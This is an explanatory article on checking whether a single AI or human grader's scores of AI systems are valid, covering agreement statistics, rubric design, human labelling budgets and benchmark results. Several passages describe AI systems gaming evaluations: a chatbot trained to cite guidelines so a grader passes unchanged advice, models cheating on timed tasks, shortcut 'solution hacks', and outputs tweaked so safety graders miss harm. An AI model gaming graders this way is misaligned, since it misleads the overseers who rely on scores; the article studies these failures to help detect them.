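# Checking whether a single grader's scores of AI systems are valid

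## What a single-grader evaluation is and what makes its score valid

A single-grader evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result depends on one grader's scores of its output. The grader is usually a large language model working from written criteria (a rubric), and sometimes one person with the relevant expertise. Developers use these evaluations for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether medical advice is safe. The quality that the score is supposed to measure is called the target property. A system can sometimes score well without having the target property, especially if it was trained against that grader.

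A model that grades 10,000 answers, or grades each answer five times, is still a single grader. If it misreads a certain kind of answer, it will do so throughout the evaluation.

### From one answer to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know how safely a chatbot answers patients' questions about combining medicines, and has a test set of 100 questions. In one, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take for a headache. The chatbot replies that, according to national guidelines, an occasional dose is fine. This is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

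Under the developer's rubric, a reply passes if it identifies any dangerous interaction and gives advice that a pharmacist would endorse. A program puts the rubric, the question and the reply into a grader prompt, the text sent to the grading model. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to documenting model graders, lists the parts of such a prompt: a role for the model, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, any reference answers, the material to grade and the output format. The grading model returns a verdict, here "pass", perhaps with an explanation. The program then reports the percentage of the 100 replies that passed, and probably nobody will read the warfarin reply again.

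The steps are the same with a human expert. The developer pays one pharmacist, who follows a guidance sheet instead of a prompt and marks each reply in a spreadsheet. A pharmacist would very likely catch the warfarin mistake, but the result still depends on one person's training and interpretation of "safe". *LLJ Cards* cites a study of social data from marginalised communities in which annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

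In pointwise grading, as above, the grader scores one answer on its own. The developer could instead have used pairwise grading, in which the grader sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A pairwise result can rank two chatbots, but it sets no minimum standard. If both recommend the ibuprofen, one of them still wins. The order of the answers can also affect the result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which model graders favoured an answer because of its position.

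If the grader's prompt includes a reference answer (a correct answer, such as "avoid ibuprofen with warfarin, because of bleeding"), the grader only has to compare the chatbot's reply with it, and the reply would probably fail. Without one, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge of pharmacology, and a grading model that makes the same mistake as the chatbot will pass the reply. But somebody has to write the reference answers, and any errors in them will carry over into the scores. Reference answers are different from reference labels, which are trusted verdicts, from qualified people or an objective check, on outputs like those the grader scores. The developer uses these labels to test the grader, without showing them to it.

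Every version so far uses answer-only judging, where the grader sees the task and the answer but no arguments for or against the answer. Researchers have also tried consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer with no opponent, and debate, where two AIs argue before the grader, whom the experimenters call the judge.

### A grader that is perfectly repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same grader, or a different one, grades the same outputs again. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the target property for a stated use. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow measurement theory from the social sciences, which treats random error, the kind that makes results vary from run to run, as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic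 error.

Suppose that 70 of the chatbot's 100 answers are right according to the reference labels, and that the grading model follows an unintended shortcut: it passes every answer that cites a guideline and fails the rest. Of the 70 right answers, 65 cite a guideline, as do 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so the grader passes 75 answers. On a second run it passes the same 75, so its repeatability is perfect.

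The grader's verdicts also match the labels fairly well, agreeing on 85 of 100 outputs. Its sensitivity, the share of outputs with the property that it passes, is 65 out of 70, or 93%. Its specificity, the share of outputs without the property that it fails, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the two sets of label frequencies, is 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. The developer could not tell from any of these figures that the grader ignores the pharmacology.

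The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its score. The chatbot learns to cite a guideline in every answer, but the quality of its advice doesn't change.

| | Right answers | Answers passed | Verdicts matching the labels | Wrong answers that the grader fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 75 | 85 | 20 of 30 |
| After training | 70 | 100 | 70 | 0 of 30 |

The distance between the score and the truth is simple arithmetic:

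score − true share = (false passes − false fails) ÷ number of outputs

Before training, the overstatement is (10 − 5) ÷ 100, or 5 points, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. After training, it is 30 points. Gaining score by using the grader's errors, instead of by having the target property, is called grader exploitation or judge hacking. It requires no intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever earns a pass. An agreement figure therefore describes a grader on a particular set of outputs, and may not hold for others.

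A framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier helps to locate the fault. They separate a background concept (everything that "safe advice" might mean), a systematised concept (the definition that the evaluator adopts), the indicator that scores the cases, and the scores themselves. The chatbot's developer had a sensible definition, but the indicator failed because the grader applied something other than the rubric. Another evaluation might go wrong a step earlier, for example with a rubric that leaves out dosage, and then even a grader that followed the rubric would give a misleading score. Model-graded evaluations usually end by reporting the grader's correlation with some reference measure, which gives only partial protection against either failure. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this correlation captures a single aspect of validity,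 and that a valid evaluation should also take account of the consequences of using the scores.

### The 2023 result and four assumptions

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a grader on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. It reported over 80% agreement between a strong model grader and people, and this became the standard justification for using a model in place of a human grader. The result is about people's preferences between chat replies, so it doesn't show that a grader can measure a different property, such as clinical safety. The guideline-counting grader above, with 85% agreement, would also have passed the 80% mark.

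Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed commonly cited papers on model graders and found four recurring assumptions behind their use. Theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that the review is not exhaustive, so it shows that people make these assumptions but does not measure how common they are.

The assumption closest to the 2023 result is that a model can act as a proxy for human judgement. Researchers have mostly defended it through convergent validity, meaning that the scores correlate with an existing measure of the same thing. This works only if the existing measure is sound, and human scores often are not. Model and human scores may also be collected differently, as with SummEval, a much-used benchmark of machine-written summaries. Its human annotators assessed five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, while later studies had model graders score summaries singly or in pairs,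 on scales such as 1 to 100. Of three papers whose prompts the review compares, one gave no definition of fluency. There is also evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the human annotators are uncertain. The earliest checks address this assumption by defining the property, collecting sound human labels, and only then measuring agreement with them.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and conflate separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. These findings challenge another assumption researchers make, that models are capable evaluators because they do well on many other tasks. A grader's written explanation is also weaker reassurance than it appears. The studies of self-explanation that Chehbouni and colleagues review examined whether the reasons were coherent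 or stable, but none tested whether they were faithful to how the model reached its score. The relevant check is to vary one feature of an answer at a time, such as its length or citations, and see whether the verdict changes when it should not.

The third assumption, scalability, mainly concerns systems that have been optimised. Developers now use model graders to produce training data and reward signals as well as to test the finished system, so training and testing are no longer clearly separate. Several studies have found that model graders inflate the scores of models from their own family. Others describe "preference leakage", in which the inflation gets worse when the model that generated the training data is closely related to the grader. To find out how much this matters in a given case, the evaluator has to test the grader on outputs from systems trained to score well on it, because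 agreement on ordinary outputs cannot settle the question. Adding graders from other model families can also help.

The remaining issue is cost. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that a model grader is generally cheaper than people, and most of their objections concern wider harms, including lost income for crowdworkers and the environmental burden of running large models. Someone validating a grader only needs to know whether the money saved justifies the wrong verdicts. They can find out by comparing the single grader with the alternatives (a panel of graders, a rule that sends hard cases to people, or a debate) and measuring how far a modest set of human labels can correct its scores.

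### Two things called adversarial testing

Evaluation reports often mention adversarial testing, which can mean either of two activities. Red-teaming tests an AI system by deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail. For example, a red team working on the medicines chatbot would write patient messages designed to draw out dangerous advice. Adversarial testing of a grader checks how it scores outputs that somebody has selected or optimised to receive a wrong verdict, such as dangerous advice with an impressive citation attached.

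An evaluation can include plenty of red-teaming but no test of the grader, which leaves the red-team result unchecked. If a red team sends 1,000 hostile messages and the grader marks 20 of the replies as harmful, the developer reports a failure rate of 2%. But if the grader catches only one in five harmful replies and raises no false alarms, the real rate is 10%. Red-teaming may even make the grader less accurate, because hostile messages tend to produce strange replies, unlike those used to measure the grader's agreement with people. Chehbouni and colleagues review a study in which small modifications to outputs led safety graders to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. That is a worst case and is little guide to the typical error rate, but a developer who has only red-teamed the chatbot cannot know which of the two applies.

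### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work and that AI collaborates with people on more than 90% of it. The share Claude leads had been below 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic offered the numbers for a demanding purpose, to let the public and governments follow how close AI is to building its own successors.

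Anthropic's method has the same parts as the chatbot evaluation. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and organised them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate Claude model, the grader, then assigned an automation level on a scale proposed by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The scale is the rubric, Claude's findings are the material to grade, and the 26% is the share of work the grader placed at AL4.

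The score depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, gives Anthropic's definitions. At the "collaboration" level (AL3), Claude does "large chunks of work under close human direction", and at the "leads" level (AL4), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. People could reasonably disagree about whether a long coding session is AL3 or AL4, and well over half of the measured work is at AL3. If the grader wrongly rated one AL3 task in ten as AL4 and made no errors in the other direction, the true figure would be about 19%. The February figure is some evidence against an error of that size, if the same grader rated both months and much of February's work had already reached AL3.

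It is also hard to say which way a Claude grader would lean. The studies of family bias concern ratings of answer quality, and the bias may or may not carry over to ratings of autonomy. Business Today noted that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The most direct evidence would come from having people who know the work rate a sample of the nodes without seeing Claude's ratings, then reporting their agreement with Claude separately for the line between AL3 and AL4.

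METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed in November with an outside assessment based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Faster progress fits with Claude doing more of the research, but it cannot show whether 26% is the right share. Outsiders also cannot fully retrace METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

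## Defining the property and collecting human labels

Under the rubric for the medicines chatbot, a reply passes if it identifies any dangerous interaction and gives advice a pharmacist would endorse. Suppose a reply warns the patient that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, then tells them to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. One grader passes it because it includes the warning, but another fails it because a patient with a headache at midnight has nobody to ask and may take the ibuprofen anyway. Both graders have followed the rubric, so neither grade can be counted as an error until the developer decides what the rubric means.

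Before grading starts, the developer has to decide what counts towards the property, what doesn't, what evidence the grader may see, and how to treat borderline cases. Each rule should be specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.

| Decision | A rule for the medicines chatbot | What would show the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The reply names the interaction and tells the patient what to do instead | Pharmacists reject replies that pass, for example because the dose is dangerous |
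| What doesn't count | Citations, tone and general advice to "see a doctor" earn nothing | Pharmacists say that for some questions "see a doctor" is the right answer |
| What the grader may see | The patient's message, the reply and a reference answer, but not which chatbot wrote it | Pharmacists cannot decide without the patient's other medicines |
| Borderline cases | A reply that names the interaction but leaves the decision to a pharmacist fails | Pharmacists who apply the rule say it fails replies they would happily give |

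No evidence could count against a rule like "the reply must be safe", because every verdict is compatible with it.

### Two results that depended on the definition

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR called none of these figures robust.

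An invented example shows how a scoring rule can move a horizon so far. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, and it succeeds honestly three times, reaches the goal by cheating four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the cheated attempts. These rates put the task beyond the model's horizon, well within it, and exactly on it, respectively. Dropping the cheated attempts inflates the success rate of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, because those attempts would otherwise have been failures. An evaluator has to choose the rule according to what the horizon is for. For example, somebody deciding whether to rely on the model's work would want cheating to count as failure.

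Science benchmarks raise a similar problem, since they usually check only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gets the answer without using the ability that the problem tests. They call a solution a "solution hack" if its answer is correct but it uses a shortcut instead of the tested ability at an essential step. They break this definition into three questions. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Does it bypass the tested ability, or is it a different legitimate method? And does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

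The same technique can count as either clean or a hack. In one of Ren and colleagues' chemistry examples, a model asked to identify a metal salt first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. This counts as clean. Another model recalled thallium sulphate from memory and checked that it contained the stated 81% of metal. This counts as a hack because the model never worked out the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

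They also showed the grader only the problem and the solution, not the reference answer or whether the final answer was right, so that it wouldn't treat every wrong answer as a shortcut. A separate check marked the answers and accepted numbers within 5% of the reference. The rules for borderline cases came from disagreements between the grader and human experts. For instance, citing a paper's equation doesn't replace a derivation, and dismissing a failed check as "rounding" counts against the solution. Honest mistakes and standard approximations don't count as hacks.

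The definition is explicit enough that a reader can argue with it. One of the paper's examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found a sequence with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack on all three questions. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer is right, and the solution seems to pass at least the third question.

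The choice of definition changed which model came first. Ren and colleagues graded 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. On final answers alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 48.1%, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 46.9%. When only correct answers without a detected shortcut counted, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 fell to 38.0%.

Even a definition this detailed left room for interpretation. Three models audited the same sample of 300 solutions with the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 26.4% as hacks, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. An evaluator using only GPT-5.2 would have reported nearly twice the rate found by either of the others. Ren and colleagues think GPT-5.2 treated the rules added to tighten the definition as permission to flag solutions. Their final detector was a majority vote of the three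 models, except that no model voted on its own solutions.

The definition also doesn't fit every kind of question. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of solutions to questions that test knowledge, because it counted recall as a shortcut even though recall was the ability being tested.

### The human grader's own errors

To check the detector's accuracy, Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, deliberately including many that an early auditor had flagged. Each solution went to one expert with a PhD in the field, who did not know the auditor's verdict. The detector agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they called clean.

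Some of those misses are plainly the grader's fault. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The early auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. Expert labels are worth paying for because experts can catch errors like this, but only if they have time to do the work themselves.

Other disagreements are harder to attribute. Each expert rechecked their own labels and corrected errors, but only one expert labelled each solution, so an expert's mistake can't be distinguished from a mistake by the detector. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the experts marked some cases as borderline. About 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or conditions that were impossible to satisfy.

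With two or more experts per output, the evaluator can see where they differ and ask why. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate. Another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Averaging the two verdicts, or having a third reviewer break the tie, would hide that the first two reviewers are judging different things.

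Tallam advises matching the remedy to the cause. If a reviewer overlooked something, the label needs correcting. If the rubric left something out, it needs changing, and the outputs already labelled need rechecking. If the question lacked necessary context, no verdict on the answer will settle the matter, and the chatbot should perhaps have asked for clarification. If reviewers disagree about priorities, such as whether to offer a refund before troubleshooting, the organisation should decide, because contractors have no authority to set its policy. For the medicines chatbot, the midnight headache is a gap in the rubric, and the organisation should decide as a matter of policy how much risk to accept in exchange for convenience.

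Reviewers' backgrounds also affect what they can detect. A pharmacist knows whether the advice is correct, but a patient can better judge whether it is possible to follow. Published research often gives too little information to judge any of this. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers evaluating long machine-written texts, in which more than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

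Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can also bias human labels. Evaluators often ask people to check a model's draft verdicts, expecting this to save time. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers then tested the same model against those labels, it appeared to perform better than it had before. Tallam doesn't name the study or give the size of the effect, so the article is mainly evidence of the bias's direction.

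Even modest anchoring would inflate measured agreement. Suppose that a grading model agrees with a pharmacist's independent verdicts on 85 of 100 replies. If the pharmacist sees the model's verdicts first and accepts 5 of the 15 they would have disputed, measured agreement rises to 90 without any improvement in the grader. People can easily avoid this by recording their verdicts before they see the model's. But answers that a system has learned to make convincing can still mislead people as well as models.

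### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes a single careful rater would accept more than one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise from ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, such as a pharmacist who doesn't know the patient's dose of warfarin. It can also arise from vagueness, where the property has no complete definition, such as when the pharmacist doesn't know how much risk "safe" allows. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* draws the same distinction, with "stereotype" as its example of a vague concept.

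Evaluators usually require one verdict per output, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They could instead ask for a response set, which is every verdict the rater considers reasonable. Forced choice loses information that can't be recovered from the labels. If 70% of pharmacists mark a reply "safe" and 30% "unsafe", each may consider only the verdict they gave reasonable. Or 40% may consider only "safe" reasonable, while the other 60% would accept either verdict and split evenly when made to choose. In the first case 30% of pharmacists consider "unsafe" reasonable, and in the second 60% do, but the recorded labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions rule out cases where a rater would accept more than one verdict.

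This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong grader. Suppose pharmacists consider 60 of 100 replies clearly safe, 20 clearly unsafe and 20 arguable, and they mark the arguable ones "safe" when forced to choose. Grader A rates the arguable replies clearly safe. Grader B rates them arguable, but marks them "unsafe" when forced to choose. The developer wants to hold back the 40 replies that a pharmacist could reasonably call unsafe.

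| | Agreement with the pharmacists' single labels | Agreement with their response sets | Replies correctly held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 40 |
| Grader B | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 |

Comparing single labels leads to choosing grader A, which passes every arguable reply. Grader B's interpretation of the replies matches the pharmacists', and its labels differ from theirs only because it breaks ties differently.

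Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with eight commercial models as graders. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The models broke ties very differently. When a model chose the negative verdict on the fluency of a summary, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. On toxicity, they ranked the graders by forced-choice agreement, and the model that was actually best, Mistral Small, came seventh of eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, although its decisions about which outputs to suppress were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

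Which grader was "actually best" depends on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often human raters would have accepted a second verdict, and they varied that rate over the range they had measured in the models. Their result shows how badly the usual method can fail if people accept second verdicts at those rates, but nobody has observed that they do. The rankings also didn't always change. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the usual method chose the right grader. The 30% is weak evidence about current graders because the models are a couple of years old, though the error arises in the same way regardless of the model.

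Guerdan and colleagues first recommend removing the indeterminacy, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. If that is impossible, they recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every verdict they consider reasonable, and comparing how often people and the grader include each verdict. Evaluators who already have many forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If only forced-choice ratings are available, they suggest comparing the full split of human ratings with the grader's, not just the majority label.

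### Dividing a budget between outputs and raters

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 replies rated once each, or 50 replies rated by 20 people each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this trade-off between the number of items, N, and the number of raters per item, K, under a budget of N × K ratings.

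The Google study described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* used a simulator that imitates how people rate. The researchers fitted the simulator to five real datasets covering toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They then used it to generate ratings for two AI models, one of which they had made worse by a controlled amount. They tried thousands of combinations of budget and raters per item to see which ones reliably detected the difference.

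The usual one to five raters per item were often too few. Capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, although a total of about 1,000 ratings could be enough if the researchers divided them well. Even many more ratings could give unreliable results if they were divided badly.

The exception is accuracy against the majority vote, where it was better to have many items with only a few raters each. This is partly because extra raters add little when most people agree, and a close vote takes many raters to settle. If 90% of qualified people would fail a reply, a majority of three randomly chosen raters gets the wrong label only about 3% of the time. If only 60% would fail it, three raters get the majority wrong 35% of the time, and even fifteen do so 21% of the time. Extra raters do reveal that a vote is close, though, and measures that compare the whole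 distribution of ratings, such as total variation, use that information. A 10–0 split and a 6–4 split give the same majority label, but their total variation distance is 0.4. In the simulations, this kind of measure also needed the smallest overall budget.

Related work mostly supports using more raters, with one apparent exception. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used seven datasets, found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses at the same total cost. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each person bringing the same habits to the many items they rate. With one error measure, this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety. On a toxicity dataset it rose from 9 to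 20, and the total budget needed also increased. The apparent exception is *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which found that rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. But that study had only three ratings per item to draw on, and comparing one rater with two does not show what would happen with ten.

These studies are all about how reliably ratings can distinguish AI systems or reproduce a result. Validating a grader is a slightly different problem because it requires trustworthy labels on individual outputs and enough bad outputs to see how many the grader misses. The general lesson should carry over, but "more than ten" is not a fixed requirement.

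### A labelling plan for 1,000 ratings

Suppose the medicines developer can pay fifteen pharmacists for 1,000 ratings in total. The developer mainly wants to compare the grading model with majority labels, so it should spend most of the budget on covering more replies. But it doesn't yet know how many replies are arguable, so it should spend some of the budget on collecting more ratings per reply.

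| Stage | Replies | Ratings for each reply | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Deep set | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Broad set | 180 | 3 | 540 |
| Repeats from the broad set | 60 | 1 more, by a pharmacist who rated it before | 60 |

The pilot is meant to find faults in the rubric. Five pharmacists rate the same 20 replies separately, then discuss every disagreement and decide whether it came from a slip, a gap in the rubric, missing context or a policy question. The developer revises the rubric and the grader's prompt, and doesn't use these labels again because they were made using the old rubric. Twenty replies may be too few if the prompt needs a lot of work. Ren and colleagues used 180 labelled solutions to refine their prompt and kept 120 for a single final test.

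The developer then draws 200 new replies at random and assigns 20 of them, also at random, to the deep set. If 30% of the chatbot's replies are wrong, as in the earlier example, the 200 will include about 60 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 67% to within about 12 percentage points. If only 2% were wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about four, so the developer would have to add replies that the grader had flagged, as Ren and colleagues did, and weight the results to match the proportions in ordinary use.

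The pharmacists work separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts or which version of the chatbot wrote each reply. For 100 of the 200 replies, including the whole deep set, they give their verdict and then say whether the opposite verdict would also be defensible. The grader answers the same two questions. This provides the paired ratings that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, but takes some extra time per reply.

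All fifteen pharmacists rate the deep set, so the developer can see whether any pharmacist is unusually strict. The developer can also repeatedly draw three of the fifteen verdicts on a reply at random and count how often the majority verdict changes. If it rarely changes, the three-person labels in the broad set are probably sound. If it changes often, the developer should treat replies that split the pharmacists 2–1 as arguable and report the grader's results on them separately.

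Each pharmacist rates four earlier replies again after a couple of weeks. If six of the 60 repeat verdicts differed from the originals, the pharmacists would be disagreeing with themselves about 10% of the time.

A different purpose would justify dividing the ratings differently. If the pilot shows that the rubric leaves raters almost no room to disagree, the developer could drop the deep set and spend its 300 ratings on 100 more replies with three raters each. If the target were a property like offensiveness, where the range of opinion is part of the result, 50 replies with 20 raters each would be a better use of the money.

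## Measuring agreement and repeatability

Once pharmacists have labelled a sample of replies, the developer can check how often the grader's verdicts match theirs. The percentage of matches can be high merely because most replies deserve to pass. Suppose the pharmacists pass 90 of 100 replies from an improved chatbot, and the grader passes 86 of those 90 and 6 of the 10 that the pharmacists fail. The grader then agrees with the pharmacists on 90% of the replies, despite passing most of the ones they fail.

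| | Pharmacists pass | Pharmacists fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But a program that passed every reply without reading it would also agree with the pharmacists on 90. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the pharmacists and the grader kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Both would pass a reply 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time, so pₑ is 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) = 0.39. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

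Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, but the six bad replies that the grader passes matter more to patients than the four good ones it fails. Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are bad. If only 2% were bad and the grader made errors at the same rates, agreement would rise to 94% while kappa fell to 0.20. The developer should therefore report sensitivity (96% here) and specificity (40%) beside kappa, and will need both later to correct the score. Ten bad replies are too few to measure specificity well. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad replies that the grader misses runs from about 26% to 88%.

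### Ties and chance in the MT-Bench figures

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of model graders. It covers 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments, collected in March and April 2026 on three public benchmarks that use pairwise grading.

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Pairs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
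| MT-Bench | Experts' preferences between chat replies, including ties | 2,391 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 350 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 2,981 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 |

Their headline finding is that agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every grader. They call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. But chance can't explain a gap that large if both figures cover the same pairs. The formula for kappa implies that

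agreement − κ = pₑ × (1 − pₒ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best grader on MT-Bench, had an agreement of 0.849 and a reported kappa of 0.51. A kappa that low would require a chance agreement of 69%, and therefore very lopsided labels, but Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as balanced. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70, 15 points below agreement. With three, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.77, 8 points below agreement. When two graders use the labels at similar rates, balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be, although Norman and colleagues argue that they raise it.

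Judging by the definitions, a better explanation is that the agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In an invented example, people choose answer A in 40 of 100 pairs, choose B in 40 and call 20 a tie. The grader chooses A in 50 pairs and B in the other 50. It matches people on 68 of the 80 pairs where they chose a winner, so its agreement without ties is 85%. Over all 100 pairs, agreement is 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. The gap between 85% and 0.47 is 38 points, of which 17 come from including the ties and 21 from correcting for chance.

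Gemini's results imply a similar split. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.51 means that Gemini agreed with people on about 67% of all pairs, so ties would account for about 17 of the 34 points. The exact split depends on how often people and each grader declared ties, but roughly half the headline gap is probably unrelated to chance.

The 2023 MT-Bench results support this reading. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 66% when they were included. With a chance agreement of one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the 2026 values. This doesn't confirm those values directly, because GPT-4 is a different grader and the 66% counts verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties.

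RewardBench has no ties in its human labels. Gemini's agreement of 0.956 there should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. JudgeBench's labels should have no ties either, but Gemini's agreement of 0.964 comes with a kappa of 0.84 instead of about 0.93. Perhaps the grader's own ties are counted differently in agreement and in kappa.

Norman and colleagues are right that "85% agreement" makes a grader on MT-Bench look better than it is. But subtracting 33 to 41 points from another evaluation's agreement figure would be a mistake, because the gap varies. It was 22 points for the guideline-counting grader and is 51 points for the grader at the start of this section. Evaluators can avoid the confusion by computing agreement and kappa on the same items and stating how they handled ties. Leaving ties out may be reasonable when testing whether the grader can spot a difference that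 people can see. It is harder to defend when the grader will rank chatbots, because a grader that picks winners among equally good answers could favour one chatbot's style.

### Why a grader's rank depends on the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, first and fourth.

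Some of this movement is probably noise. The graders' kappas on MT-Bench span only 0.135, so neighbouring graders differ by about 0.007 on average. The standard error of one kappa from 2,391 pairs is about 0.015, even if every pair is independent. Llama ranked fifth on MT-Bench, just 0.05 behind the leader. But its kappa fell from 0.47 there to 0.28 on JudgeBench, a drop too large to dismiss as noise. JudgeBench tests whether a grader can recognise a correct answer, whereas MT-Bench tests whether it shares people's preferences.

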